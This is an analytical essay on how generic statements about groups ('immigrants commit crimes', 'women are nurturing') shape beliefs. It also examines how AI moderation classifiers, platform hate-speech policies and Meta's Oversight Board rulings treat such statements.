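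In this theory, *p* is a prediction about the next member of the group, not a count of current members. Tessler and Goodman borrow an example from Cohen. Even if all nine Supreme Court justices had even social security numbers, "Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers" would sound false, because nobody would therefore expect the next justice to have one. Beliefs about causes thus affect how people judge a generic. But the model covers only what listeners conclude about how many members have a trait, and listeners may also draw conclusions about why those members have it.

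### Does a generic imply a shared nature?

Essentialism is the belief that members of a group share a deep, fixed nature that explains their traits. An essentialist about Velmians would expect a Velmian baby adopted at birth by non-Velmians to grow up to bathe at dawn.

Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek reported in 2012 that generics can produce this belief even about an invented group. They showed four-year-olds and adults a picture book about "Zarpies", who varied in race, age and sex so that nothing obvious marked them as a natural group. Some participants heard generics, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", while others heard the same thing about one particular Zarpie at a time. Children and adults who heard generics gave more essentialist answers afterwards. In another study, the researchers described Zarpies to parents in essentialist terms, and these parents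 then used more generics when discussing the book with their children. Together the studies suggest that parents can pass essentialist beliefs on to their children without stating them.

In 2021, Rachel Leshin, Leslie and Rhodes published a preregistered online version with 204 children aged four and a half to eight. They measured two parts of essentialism separately and found that generics strengthened both. Children who heard generics were more inclined to think that the group's traits came from something inside its members, and that people could not easily move in or out of the group. Other experiments had similar results. According to a summary in *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (2025), people who learned about a fictional group from generic sentences were later more likely to use the group's characteristics as explanations.

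Alexander Noyes and Frank Keil explain the effect differently. They distinguish a kind, a category that lets us infer a lot about its members, from an essence, which is only one possible reason we can. Monks are a kind, because knowing that someone is a monk lets us predict a good deal about his day. The predictions hold because of the monastery's rules, not an essence that monks share.

Noyes and Keil (2019), in *Generics designate kinds but not always essences*, found that generics increased essentialism in adults when the traits were biological, but not when they were cultural or neutral. They also found that people who believed a category was a kind produced more generics about it, whether they thought the kind was natural or socially constructed. This offers another explanation for the parents in the 2012 study. They may have used more generics because they had learned that Zarpies were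 a real kind, whether they thought of that kind as natural or social.

The 2012 study had also mixed biological and cultural traits, so it was hard to tell what the traits themselves contributed. In *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, Noyes and Keil (2020) separated the two. They taught 240 American children aged four to nine about an invented group of people called Vawnsies. Half the children heard generics about biological traits, such as "Vawnsies have freckles on their feet", and half heard generics about cultural ones, such as "Vawnsies love eating red flowers". The researchers then asked the children whether an individual had a trait "because he's a Vawnsie", and whether a baby born to a Vawnsie but raised by an American would have it.

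The children accepted "because he's a Vawnsie" 87% of the time, and well above chance for both types of trait. But they expected the baby to have a biological trait 65% of the time and a cultural trait only 27% of the time. The four- and five-year-olds didn't distinguish between the two types, but they didn't default to essentialism either, and expected the trait only 38% of the time. By six or seven, children expected biological traits 69% of the time and cultural traits 23% of the time.

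This is good evidence that a generic does not force an essentialist reading. It is weaker evidence that generic wording has no essentialist effect, because every child heard the baby's traits introduced in generics. The 38% among the youngest children might have been lower if they had heard only about individual Vawnsies, the comparison Rhodes and her colleagues made. Both teams could be right if generic wording pushes listeners toward essentialism but the nature of the trait matters more.

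Gender could be an exception. Noyes and Keil point to earlier research in which children thought girls were born with even a trait like "likes to sew", while adults thought this only of physical traits. They suggest that children may hear more biological generics about gender and see more apparent physical differences, and they warn against extending findings about gender to other social categories. The warning also applies in reverse, so how children responded to generics about Vawnsies tells us little about what they would conclude from "women are nurturing".

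Nadya Vasilyeva, Alison Gopnik and Tania Lombrozo have studied what they call a structural understanding of generics, in which a listener attributes a trait to the position a group occupies. For example, a listener might think that girls do something more than boys because of how a school treats them. In a 2018 experiment with 156 children and adults, the researchers found signs of this thinking in children as young as three or four, although even the five- and six-year-olds did not match the adults. A listener who knows how the group's position constrains its members can accept the generic and predict that most of them will have the trait, without believing it is part of their nature.

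These findings suggest that readers will interpret two of the test sentences differently. "Black Americans face discrimination in housing" names an outside cause, so readers have little reason to look for one in the people. "Immigrants commit crimes" names no cause, so some readers will think of poverty, age or policing, and others of character. If Noyes and Keil are right, a program should not treat the two sentences as equally essentialist just because both are generics.

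### Judging individuals

A belief about a group can be generic ("men are strong") or statistical ("a certain share of men are strong"). Hammond and Cimpian (2017), in *Investigating the cognitive structure of stereotypes*, asked which form is more central to stereotypes and found that generic beliefs better predicted people's social judgments. Someone could therefore give a reasonable estimate of how many men are strong and still judge a particular man mostly by the belief that men are strong.

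In *Generics and Stereotypes*, the slides for a talk on this work, Cimpian reports that the finding did not seem to come from participants trying to look good. He suggests that generic beliefs are easier to reason with. To judge an individual from a statistic, we have to keep the number in mind and allow for the chance that this person is different, whereas we can apply "men are strong" immediately. If that is right, people who tend to go with their first answer should rely on generic beliefs more than people who stop to check.

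The result is a correlation, and the two answers may agree partly because the questions are similar. Saying how true it is that men are strong may be more like judging a man than like estimating a percentage.

Researchers dispute whether stereotypes are mainly generic. Lin Bian and Cimpian claimed that they are, in a debate about whether stereotypes are accurate. *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, a reply published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, objected that they offered no evidence for this claim and ignored the data on accuracy. The objection is serious, because anyone can protect the view that stereotypes are inaccurate by declaring that they were never about numbers. Hammond and Cimpian provide some evidence that generic beliefs matter separately from statistical ones, but this doesn't show that the statistics are irrelevant,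 or that a stereotype backed by accurate figures is as misleading as one without them.

Correcting the numbers therefore might not correct the judgment. A reader who learns that only 0.9% of the men in a town are violent offenders may remember the figure and still be wary of the next man they meet, because they can still hold "men are violent" as a separate belief.

### Denying and correcting a generic

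There are two easily confused ways to deny "immigrants commit crimes". "It is not true that immigrants commit crimes" rejects the generalization, while "immigrants don't commit crimes" replaces it with the opposite one. Tessler and Goodman discuss a similar sentence, "sharks don't eat people", which sounds wrong even though almost no shark has ever eaten anyone. Almost no animals eat people, so a listener who hears that sharks don't will conclude that no shark does. Their model gives the sentence a score of only about 0.4, somewhat on the false side. People commit few crimes in general, so "immigrants don't commit crimes" should sound too strong for the same reason, and a single news report of a crime by an immigrant will seem to refute it.

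Citing exceptions may not work either. Wodak, Leslie and Rhodes (2015) use the example "boys don't cry", which people endorse although most boys do cry. If the speaker means that boys shouldn't cry, an effective reply would have to say that there is nothing wrong with boys crying, and a fact-check about how many boys cry would leave that out.

Even a successful denial can leave part of the original message intact. Suppose a child hears "Zarpies hate ice cream" and an adult answers, "No, Zarpies love ice cream." The adult has corrected the content but repeated the suggestion that Zarpies are a kind of people with shared tastes. The adult could instead limit the claim to one Zarpie by saying, "No, just this one hates ice cream."

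*Form Over Content* (2019), a conference presentation, compared these strategies in studies with 237 children aged five to seven. Children held stronger essentialist beliefs when a correction contradicted a generic's content but kept its form than when the correction narrowed its scope. *Speaking of Kinds* (Foster-Hanson, Leslie and Rhodes, 2022) followed up with two preregistered studies of 497 children aged four to seven, one using invented groups of people and animals and the other using gender. Narrowing a generic to a single individual made children less likely to believe that the category could explain what its members are like.

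The gender study suggests that a correction can have some effect even on a category that children already know well and tend to essentialize. But an honest speaker often can't use the correction that worked. If 30% of Velmians hate ice cream, "just this one" is false. A truthful correction would have to say "some Velmians" or give the figure, and neither is the same as pointing to one person. The 2010 result for "most" gives some reason to think that a quantifier would at least keep listeners from overestimating prevalence. It doesn't show whether they would stop looking for an explanation in the group's nature.

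A statement of equality can also imply a difference. Eleanor Chestnut and Ellen Markman (2018) studied sentences like "girls are as good as boys at math", which make boys the standard for girls. People normally use the more typical or prominent thing as the standard, which is why "tents are like houses" sounds better than "houses are like tents". In comparisons of ability, the natural standard is whoever is better. Chestnut and Markman gave adults summaries of real evidence that the sexes are equally good at math, and varied only which sex was the standard. Readers attributed more natural ability to whichever sex was the standard. They found the same for verbal ability in a second experiment.

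In a third experiment, participants who were asked directly said that such sentences did not favor either sex. Yet the same wording had affected readers, so asking people to check it for bias would have missed the effect. People who label examples for a classifier could miss it too. "Girls and boys are equally good at math" avoids making either sex the standard, though it is still a generic about both. Whether a language model should avoid generics altogether is a separate question, and narrower wording might have drawbacks.

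*Generics in science communication* (2026) offers some evidence that careful wording doesn't make a sentence less convincing. Laypeople, scientists and language models judged conclusions of scientific studies, written either as generics or in more limited forms. Overall, the human participants thought the generic versions applied more widely, but they found conclusions in the past tense more credible. So "the treatment helped patients" may be easier to believe than "the treatment helps patients", and it also claims less. Earlier research found no difference in how widely laypeople applied the two forms, so the effect may depend on who is reading. The study also covers a different setting, and people don't react to a summary of a medical trial as they do to a remark about immigrants.

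### From sixteen sentences to one post

The children in Noyes and Keil's study heard sixteen generics about Vawnsies in one sitting, each with a picture, and knew nothing else about them. This is a sensible way to test whether generics can create a belief. But a post about immigrants is one sentence, and its adult readers have heard about immigrants for years, know some, and may distrust the person posting. The experiments on correction also used children, and tested their beliefs soon after the correction. None of these studies measured how much one post or chatbot reply changes an adult's view of a real group, or whether the change lasts until the next day.

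Tessler and Goodman's model gives a reason to expect a smaller effect on readers who already know the group. Suppose a reader who has lived among Velmians is 95% sure that one in ten of them cheats at cards, and thinks there is a 5% chance that half of them do. After the reader sees "Velmians cheat at cards", their average estimate rises from 12% to about 18%, whereas the stranger's estimate about bathing at dawn rose from 24% to 78%. People should be more easily swayed about groups they have little experience of, which for many readers include the minorities they know about mostly from the news.

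Repetition could matter more than any single post, depending on how readers interpret it. If the reader assumes that each new speaker has an independent threshold in mind, the estimate rises from 18% after one post to 33% after two and 45% after three, though Tessler and Goodman do not test this extension. If the reader assumes that everyone means the same thing by the sentence, the estimate stays at 18%. In either case, a platform that judges each post separately would be judging the same sentence three times.

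## Expressed attitude as the test for hateful speech

A moderator needs a reason to act on a generic statement such as "Velmians cheat at cards." The reason could be the attitude the statement expresses, what it asserts about the group, or what it is likely to cause. Policies often combine these reasons without distinguishing them, although they can lead to opposite verdicts on the same statement.

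### Three tests

A sentence is hateful under the expressed-attitude test if it expresses hostility toward a protected group. Under a content test, it is hateful if it makes a certain kind of claim, such as that a group is less intelligent than others, even if the speaker makes it calmly. Under an effect test, it is hateful if it is likely to lead to harm such as violence or discrimination.

Suppose a retired headmaster writes in a school newsletter, with obvious fondness, that Velmian children are happiest working with their hands and shouldn't have to struggle with algebra. His statement passes the attitude test because it expresses no hostility, but it fails a content test that prohibits claims of lesser ability. Its effect depends on whether teachers read the newsletter and believe him. "I can't stand Velmians" gets the opposite results on the two tests because it is plainly hostile but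 makes no claim about what Velmians are like.

The attitude a sentence expresses can also differ from the attitude its author holds. A bored teenager may post an insult without caring about the group, and a committed bigot may post a neutral-sounding statistic. A 2025 review, *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, found that major platforms often make the author's intent a criterion in their rules, but that researchers seldom consider it when they label examples and build detectors. Twitter's rules defined hateful entities partly as those that "systematically and intentionally" promoted hateful conduct. A typical detector, however, receives only a short text. ToxicBERT, a classifier that the review discusses, flags a joking death threat about unwashed dishes as a real one.

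The review recommends showing labelers the whole conversation and asking users about their purpose before they post. The conversation might show whether "men are violent" came up in a discussion of women's shelters or in a quarrel. But labelers may interpret the extra context differently, and user histories raise privacy concerns. Intent is also a poor guide for judging text that a language model wrote, because labelers can't infer a model's motives from a posting history.

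Researchers' definitions of hate speech mostly start from attitude. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, broke 20 definitions from papers, platforms, official documents and chatbots into 14 elements. They combined the most common elements into a basic definition, under which hate speech "conveys malevolent intentions" toward people because of characteristics ascribed to their group. Only some of the 20 definitions mentioned consequences or implicit hate. Melis and colleagues' own wording for implicit hate lists stereotypes, along with irony and misinformation, as a form of indirect or coded language. That describes a bigot who hides behind a stereotype, but not the headmaster, who isn't hiding anything.

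The philosopher Alexander Brown argues in *What Is Hate Speech?* (2017) that hatred is not essential to hate speech. He thinks the term covers a family of overlapping kinds of speech with no single feature in common. His claim about hatred is plausible because a publisher might print racist pamphlets purely for money. Someone who favors the attitude test can answer that the pamphlets express hatred even if the publisher feels none, but this answer works less well for pamphlets full of sober, false statistics than for pamphlets full of abuse. If Brown is right, a company can't use the word "hate" to settle what its rule should cover, and has to decide which kinds of speech it wants to stop and why.

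### What current policies look for

OpenAI's moderation service has a hate category for content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" based on characteristics such as race, gender or religion, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). "Expresses" is about attitude and "incites" is about the effect on an audience, while "promotes" could be about either. Hateful content about other groups, such as chess players, counts as harassment.

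The training data went further than this definition. For details of how it labels content, OpenAI still refers developers to a 2022 paper by Markov and colleagues, whose taxonomy treats "derogatory stereotypes" as hateful and neutral statements about group identity as acceptable. One of their examples of a milder hateful statement is a generic that calls an unnamed group dishonest. Early versions of their classifier flagged the bare phrase "black women" as hateful. To correct this, they generated sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which they labeled hateful if the subject was a demographic group and safe if it was an object such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised the classifier's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. These sentences have hardly any tone, so their labels depend on what they say and about whom,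 and the classifier in effect learned to judge partly by content.

Google's Perspective API, a free service that scores comments, will close on December 31, 2026, according to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs it. One of its labels is for identity attacks. The documentation of the *perspective package*, software for using the service, describes these as "negative or hateful comments targeting someone because of their identity". "Hateful" suggests a test of attitude, but "negative" could refer to a comment's tone or to what it claims.

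Jigsaw's official definition of toxicity, Perspective's main score, depends on a comment's effect. A toxic comment is a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make people leave a discussion". In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object that the same comment can repel some readers and attract others, and they cite research in which hostility toward an opposing group was the strongest predictor of sharing on Facebook and Twitter. They also found that the labeling instructions did not match the definition, because a comment could count as toxic for rudeness alone. Whether people leave a discussion is a particularly poor measure of the harm in generics, since flattering stereotypes drive almost nobody away and readers who agree with an unflattering one may stay longer because of it.

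MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI safety benchmarks, classes a response as hateful if it demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of sensitive personal characteristics. Meta uses almost the same wording for Llama Guard 4, its downloadable safety classifier, whose NVIDIA-hosted model card covers responses that "demean or dehumanize people". Whether a response dehumanizes people depends mostly on its content, but "demean" could refer to the speaker's contempt, the claim itself or its effect on people's standing.

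Developers can also give Llama Guard 4 a longer description of each category. The description of hate in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* prohibits "hateful" content about protected groups and, in a separate sentence, content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes". The second sentence doesn't require hostility, so it could cover a politely worded generic. For the first Llama Guard, Meta prohibited "hateful, derogatory, or demeaning sentiments", which is much closer to a pure attitude test. Since developers can edit the description, the same classifier may apply different tests in different products.

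YouTube uses all three tests. Its *Hate speech policy* prohibits content whose purpose is to incite hatred, claims that a protected group is "physically or mentally inferior, deficient, or diseased", and stereotypes that incite or promote hatred, including material "treating them as factual". It also allows penalties when a creator exposes a protected group to a risk of physical harm. The content test is clearest in the policy's exception for documentaries, which allows a film about the history of theories of racial inferiority but not one claiming that science supports such a theory today, even if its narrator is polite.

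TikTok's rules for advertisers are stricter in some respects. Its *Discrimination, Harassment, and Bullying* policy, updated in June 2026, prohibits ads that express or encourage "hatred, contempt, or disgust" toward protected groups, including through harmful stereotypes. It separately prohibits "harmful generalizations about religious beliefs" and any suggestion that one protected group is inherently superior or inferior to another. These rules don't show how TikTok treats ordinary posts.

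### The argument against relying on attitude

The seven test sentences raised the suspicion that rules against hostility miss harmful generics. As an argument, it has three premises:

1. The rule acts only on speech that expresses hostility toward a protected group.
2. Some generics about protected groups express no hostility.
3. Some of those generics do the harm that the rule exists to prevent.

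If all three are true, the rule misses part of the harm it is meant to prevent. But the argument needs at least one sentence that is both harmful and free of hostility, and for each of the two most obvious examples, one of these conditions is in doubt.

"Women are nurturing" usually expresses affection. It may still do harm, for instance if an employer who believes it steers women away from jobs that call for toughness, or if a court assumes that a father is the worse parent. But hate speech rules probably don't exist to prevent this kind of harm. Many people who want such rules would regard these assumptions as a problem for employers, schools and courts to address.

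"Immigrants commit crimes" could cause a more relevant kind of harm, because people who believe it may refuse to rent to immigrants, support their expulsion or even attack them. But many readers will find the statement hostile, in which case the rule would apply.

More convincing examples lie between the two. If teachers believe the headmaster, Velmian children will get less algebra and fewer chances, although he wishes them well. Similarly, a volunteer at a food bank might say, "Immigrants commit crimes because they have no other way to live." She expresses pity and names an outside cause, so her listeners have less reason to blame immigrants' character. They may still overestimate how many immigrants offend, and a landlord who is afraid of crime may turn immigrants away whatever its cause. These examples support the argument if the rule is meant partly to prevent discrimination, but probably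 not if it is meant only to prevent threats and intimidation.

### Do the rules look only for hostility?

The policies above show that the premise about hostility doesn't hold for many current rules. It also doesn't hold for Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which defines hateful conduct as "direct attacks against people" and treats some generalizations as attacks. The premise fits the basic definition by Melis and colleagues and the original Llama Guard wording much better.

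But adding content clauses doesn't remove the problem, because of the conditions attached to them. The table applies the policy wording to the two sentences and shows what a careful reader could conclude, which may differ from what a classifier does.

| Rule | "Women are nurturing" | "Immigrants commit crimes" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hate category | Allowed, since it expresses no hate | Doubtful, since immigrants are not on the list |
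| Perspective, identity attack | Allowed, since it is not negative | Covered if a claim about a whole group targets "someone" |
| Llama Guard 4, short wording | Allowed, unless typecasting demeans | Doubtful, since the list has national origin but not immigration status |
| Llama Guard 4, long wording | Allowed, since the stereotype is not negative | Prohibited if it counts as a stereotype |
| YouTube | Allowed | Prohibited if it promotes hatred |
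| TikTok, advertising | Probably allowed | Prohibited if the stereotype is harmful |

Whether the sentence about immigrants counts as hateful depends as much on the list of protected groups as on the test. YouTube and TikTok list immigration status, but OpenAI does not. A lawyer could argue that "immigrants" implies a nationality or race, but the same sentence would then be hateful only in countries where most immigrants belong to a minority.

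YouTube prohibits stereotypes that incite or promote hatred, and TikTok treats harmful stereotypes as a form of hatred, contempt or disgust. A moderator who finds no hatred in a stereotype may therefore allow it, even though the policy mentions stereotypes. The long Llama Guard wording avoids this problem but risks prohibiting too much. It doesn't mention evidence, context or purpose, so "perpetuates negative stereotypes" might cover a researcher's accurate summary of crime figures if readers could take it as support for a stereotype.

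### Can a calm generic be hostile?

Someone could defend the attitude test by arguing that asserting a damaging generic always expresses hostility. A person who calmly remarks that Velmians steal, just as a Velmian colleague sits down, has insulted that colleague. The speaker could have described a particular theft but chose to accuse a whole people. On this view, only harmless generics are free of hostility, so the argument against the test fails.

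This defense changes the test from attitude to content. A labeler who calls the remark hostile only because its claim is damaging has judged the content and recorded the result as an attitude. Judging content might give good results, but the policy would need a standard for which claims are damaging enough, or else each labeler will decide privately. The defense would also wrongly count as hostile the food bank volunteer and a woman who, after years of abuse, warns her daughter that "men are violent."

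The test also leaves out harm that doesn't depend on the speaker's attitude. In *Language and Race* (2012), the philosophers Rae Langton, Sally Haslanger and Luvell Anderson discuss generics about races alongside slurs and hate speech. A slur typically conveys contempt through the word itself, but a generic can suggest that a trait belongs to the nature of the race. Listeners may take this for granted because nobody has openly claimed it. A well-meaning speaker can pass on the suggestion as easily as a bigot. It is less clear how often listeners pick it up, since Noyes and Keil found that children who heard generics about cultural traits mostly did not conclude that the traits were inborn.

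*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington et al., 2025) offers a way to classify generic statements about groups without deciding whether the speaker is hostile. It builds on the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between the words someone utters, what the person does in uttering them, and what happens as a result. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" utters a question about ability, makes a request and, if the listener complies, gets the salt. The paper treats stereotyping and demeaning as things a system does with words. In this account, the harm is a result of those acts, which help to entrench an unjust social hierarchy.

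In their taxonomy, a stereotyping statement presents a group's members as similar to one another and different from outsiders, and treats the trait it attributes to them as a mark of genuine membership. This category expressly includes neutral and flattering stereotypes, such as those of benevolent sexism. "Women are nurturing" fits well, since it can imply that a woman who isn't nurturing is less of a woman. A demeaning statement lowers a group by setting it apart, without making the trait a mark of genuine membership. "Immigrants commit crimes" seems to fit this second category, because hardly anyone thinks a law-abiding immigrant is less of an immigrant. The taxonomy therefore puts the two sentences in different categories, although people would commonly call both stereotypes.

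This strengthens the case that stereotypes need not be hostile. It does less to show that they are harmful, because Corvi and colleagues build harm into their definitions. They define stereotyping and demeaning as acts whose effects include entrenching a harmful hierarchy, and they hold that this effect occurs as soon as a system produces the text, before anyone reads it and before any change in beliefs or feelings. Anyone who thinks a text must be read to cause harm will reject this. The taxonomy is still useful for labeling, but a count of stereotyping statements doesn't measure how much damage they do.

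### Which harm, and when it justifies blocking

Whether nonhostile generics do the harm that a rule is meant to prevent depends on which harm that is. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends laws against hate speech as protection from group defamation. He argues that people need assurance that others will treat them as members of society in good standing, so that they can work, shop and walk down the street without having to defend their right to be there, and that hate speech undermines this assurance. He considers the word "hate" misleading because the laws he defends address this damage rather than the speaker's passions.

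Waldron draws on *Beauharnais v. Illinois*, a 1952 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld a state law against group libel. The law applied to publications that ascribed "depravity, criminality, unchastity, or lack of virtue" to people of a particular race or religion and exposed them to contempt or led to disorder. It therefore had both a content test and an effect test, and a generic statement associating a race with crime could have met the content test even in the mildest language. Truth alone was not a defense, since Illinois also required good motives. The Court has never formally overruled the decision, but later free speech rulings have left it with little force.

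Waldron is concerned with what people see around them every day. On his account, "immigrants commit crimes" could do the relevant harm without any abuse, especially when it is widely repeated, but a single offhand remark would do little. "Women are nurturing" would rarely qualify, since it doesn't suggest that women have no place in society, though it may confine them to a particular one. Corvi and colleagues are concerned more broadly with unjust hierarchies, which could include the harm done by both sentences. A policy team that hasn't chosen between these purposes can't tell whether its rule is missing something or working as intended.

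The evidence for harm is also incomplete. Even if the results for invented groups carry over to real ones, the harm Waldron describes occurs only if people then treat members of those groups worse. That is plausible, since people act on stereotypes, but it is unknown how much a calmly worded generic adds to the effect of what its readers already believe.

Even if a generic does harm, blocking it may not be justified. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered two posts about transgender women's use of women's bathrooms and participation in women's sports. In its *Multiple Case Decision*, the majority found that restricting the posts was too weakly linked to preventing harm to transgender people. Neither post created a likely or imminent risk of incitement to violence, and the majority thought that suppressing speech on a matter of public debate should have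 to meet a high threshold. Restrictions on generics would seldom meet it, because any harm generics do usually comes from gradual changes in belief.

Someone who accepts the argument about missed harm can therefore still oppose removing the sentences. A platform could add context to a generic about crime or recommend it less widely, and either would interfere less with debate than deletion. The case for a high threshold is weaker for an AI developer deciding what its own model should write. If a model writes "most violent offenders are men" instead of "men are violent", its users can still say either.

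## Meta's rules on generalizations about groups

Meta has made the best-documented attempt to write a rule about generalizations. The Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's decisions on individual posts, quotes Meta's internal guidelines in its published rulings and describes what happened when reviewers applied them to posts.

### Qualities, behavior and "some"

Until January 2025, Meta removed "generalizations" and "unqualified behavioral statements" that linked a protected group with crime. The Oversight Board's *Criminal Allegations Based on Nationality* (2024) gives Meta's internal definitions. A generalization is an assertion about people's "inherent qualities", and a behavioral statement is a claim about what a group does. A behavioral statement is unqualified if it "explicitly" attributes the behavior to all or a majority of the group, and qualified if it covers only certain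 people or events. Meta allowed qualified statements, such as those that cite a statistic, describe the writer's own experience or refer to a particular war or crime.

Under these definitions, "Velmians are thieves" is a generalization, "all Velmians steal" is an unqualified behavioral statement, and "Velmians stole our cattle during the war" is a qualified one. The rule applied only to a list of damaging claims, such as comparisons with criminals, so it never covered "women are nurturing" or "autistic people avoid eye contact".

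Qualities and behavior are hard to separate for crime, because a thief is someone who steals. Meta may have been trying to single out claims about a group's nature, but a reviewer can't tell from the choice between "are thieves" and "steal" whether the writer thinks stealing is part of the group's nature.

"Velmians steal" is harder still. It doesn't explicitly attribute stealing to all or most Velmians, so it doesn't meet the definition of an unqualified statement, but it doesn't mention particular people or events either. Meta's guidelines told reviewers to remove a behavioral statement if the user had not made clear which type it was. In practice, whether most generics about crime were removed depended on this default.

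Meta's rules treated "Some immigrants are criminals" as safe. They divide attacks into two tiers, and Tier 1, which covers the most severe attacks, exempts groups "representing less than half of a group". "Some" doesn't strictly mean less than half, since the statement would still be true if all immigrants were criminals. But most readers would take it to mean a minority, and a user who wants to suggest a larger share can get the exemption by adding "some".

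The same clause exempts groups "described as having carried out violent or sexual crimes". This must refer to subgroups such as Velmian murderers. Otherwise, calling Velmians murderers would remove their protection against being called murderers.

### Seven reviews of a Swedish post

The Oversight Board's *Violence against women* (2023) concerns two posts by an Instagram user in Sweden. The first was a recording of a woman describing a violent relationship. The user wrote in the caption that "men murder, rape and abuse women mentally and physically" and that this happens "all the time, every day". The user also included a helpline number and mentioned the International Day for the Elimination of Violence against Women.

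A classifier flagged the post the same day, and a bug caused Meta's system to send it twice to the same two reviewers, who both judged it hate speech each time. When the user appealed, one of them upheld the removal. A system for catching wrongful removals then sent the post back to the same pair, who both confirmed their decision, bringing the total to seven reviews with the same verdict.

After the Board selected the case, Meta's experts decided that the verdict was wrong. The sentence about men was unqualified on its own, but they considered it qualified in context because the post offered help to victims, described one woman's experience and treated violence against women as a social problem. Most of the Board agreed, reading the sentence as a description of the men who commit such violence. Some members thought it was clearly unqualified. Their reading is understandable, although "all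 the time, every day" describes how often the violence happens and doesn't specify how many men commit it.

The reviewers could hardly have reached the result that Meta later called correct, because their guidelines didn't include the contextual cues that Meta's experts relied on. The experts also cited the user's "clear intent" to raise awareness, but Meta generally doesn't let reviewers consider intent because it thinks guessing at intent "invites subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement". When the Board asked for guidance that would have led reviewers to the right answer, Meta pointed to confidential instructions that were irrelevant to the case.

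Meta admitted that reviewers working at scale struggle to tell qualified from unqualified statements "without taking a careful reading of context into account". Those reviewers often have only seconds for each post. Removing unclear cases by default saves time, but it also leads a hurried reviewer who notices no context to remove the post.

In the user's second post, a woman calls herself a man-hater but says she doesn't hate all men. She compares fear of men to fear of snakes, explaining that many snakes are harmless but the venomous ones make people wary of snakes in general. Meta removed the video as an expression of hatred and said the snake passage was arguably a violation too. The Board restored it, over some members' objections, because the woman was condemning violence and explaining her fear. Her comparison fairly describes how people generalize from a dangerous few, but a rule against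 comparing people to animals might have prohibited it.

The Board noted that most people who kill women are men, but that Meta prohibited the phrase "Men kill women" unless the user explained it. This followed from a decision to protect every group equally. Notes from a 2019 Meta policy forum show that the company had considered treating gender differently, partly because people found "boys are gross" less severe than the same remark about trans people. One option was to protect gender only against the most severe attacks. But men received more of those attacks and women received more of the milder ones, so Meta would have removed more attacks on men than on women. Many women's groups also preferred the existing rule because they feared a backlash if women got special protection.

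Meta said in its *First Bundled Case About Violence Against Women* (2023) that it was exploring clearer guidance on generalizations and behavioral statements, and that it would look for ways to state publicly that users may condemn gender-based violence. In late November 2026, the policy still had no specific exception for such condemnation.

### Criminal allegations by nationality

Meta had removed the next three posts and itself referred them to the Board, which ruled on them in September 2024. A Facebook post in Arabic called Russians and Americans criminals, adding that Americans were "more honorable" because they admitted their crimes. A Threads reply in a discussion of the war in Gaza mentioned genocide and said that "all Israelis are criminals". An Instagram comment responding to a video of men surrounding a woman said that "all Indians are rapists".

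The Oversight Board ordered Meta to restore the Facebook post and upheld the other two removals. An expert report had found that the Arabic post was most plausibly about the two states or their policies, and the post's comparison of two major powers supported that reading. In the other posts, the majority took "all" as a strong sign that the writers meant the people and found nothing that clearly pointed to a government.

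The Israeli case does not fit well with the Board's recommendation. The Board proposed that Meta allow criminal allegations about a nationality when the people named are likely to stand for a state, such as soldiers or officials, or when the crime is usually associated with states, such as an atrocity. Genocide is such a crime, and the reply came in a conversation about a war. The majority decided that "all" outweighed this context. But a person angry at a government may well write "all Israelis" or "all Russians" without considering whether every citizen is guilty.

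A minority objected to both removals because they thought Meta should have to show that harm was likely and imminent, and that milder measures, such as limiting sharing of the posts, showing them to fewer people or adding labels, would not work. The majority pointed to rising antisemitism, tensions between India and Pakistan, and the cumulative effect of many similar posts during a crisis. These are reasons to worry about such posts in general, but they are weaker evidence that a particular reply on Threads would contribute to imminent harm.

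The Board also suggested that reviewers could look at words such as "all" and "the", but its advice about "the" is contradictory. In the summary of the decision, the Board groups "the Americans commit crimes" with "all Americans commit crimes" as possible signs of a claim about an entire people. In the full text, it says that "the Americans" may refer to "a particular group or location", which would make the sentence less of a generalization. Only the full text has value as precedent, but a policy team might well read the summary instead.

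In English, "the" before a group's name can refer to particular members or to the whole group. "The Americans have landed" is about particular Americans, while "the Americans love baseball" is about the nation. The test is even less useful in other languages. Arabic normally uses the definite article in generics, so its presence in the Facebook post would be very weak evidence for either reading, and Russian has no articles. The Board did warn that such signals vary between languages.

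In *Criminal Allegations Based on Nationality* (2024), Meta agreed that its policy should distinguish more clearly between states and people, and said in November 2024 that it was assessing whether the proposed exception was feasible. Two years later, the public policy still does not include the exception. Meta had earlier suggested leaving hard cases to its specialist teams, but the Board objected that ordinary reviewers, who see most posts, could not apply a rule reserved for specialists.

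The Board had also asked Meta to publish its audits of how accurately people and machines enforce the policy, in a form that allows comparison between languages. Meta offered to share accuracy data with the Board confidentially. In a later decision, the Board again urged Meta to carry out the recommendation. Without published figures, outsiders can't tell whether the Swedish case was rare or typical.

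### The January 2025 rewrite

In January 2025, Meta renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and loosened many of its rules. The policy's change log shows that Meta deleted the statement that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion", which had been part of the reason for the policy.

Meta also deleted its ban on direct expressions of hatred and dislike toward protected groups, such as "I hate" and "I don't like". The new policy still bars insults about character, including allegations of dishonesty and "basic criminality", and insults about intelligence. It also bars "unsupported comparisons" of protected groups' inherent intellectual capacity.

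Training material for people who work on Meta's content allows more than the public text. According to The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules*, "ALL behavioral statements (qualified and non-qualified)" are now acceptable under this material. Meta therefore no longer has to distinguish between the two types.

The table shows how the public wording and the leaked material apply to some invented posts. Velmians are a nationality, so the policy protects them in both tiers.

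| Post | Before January 2025 | After January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate Velmians" | Removed | Allowed |
| "Velmians are liars" | Removed | Removed |
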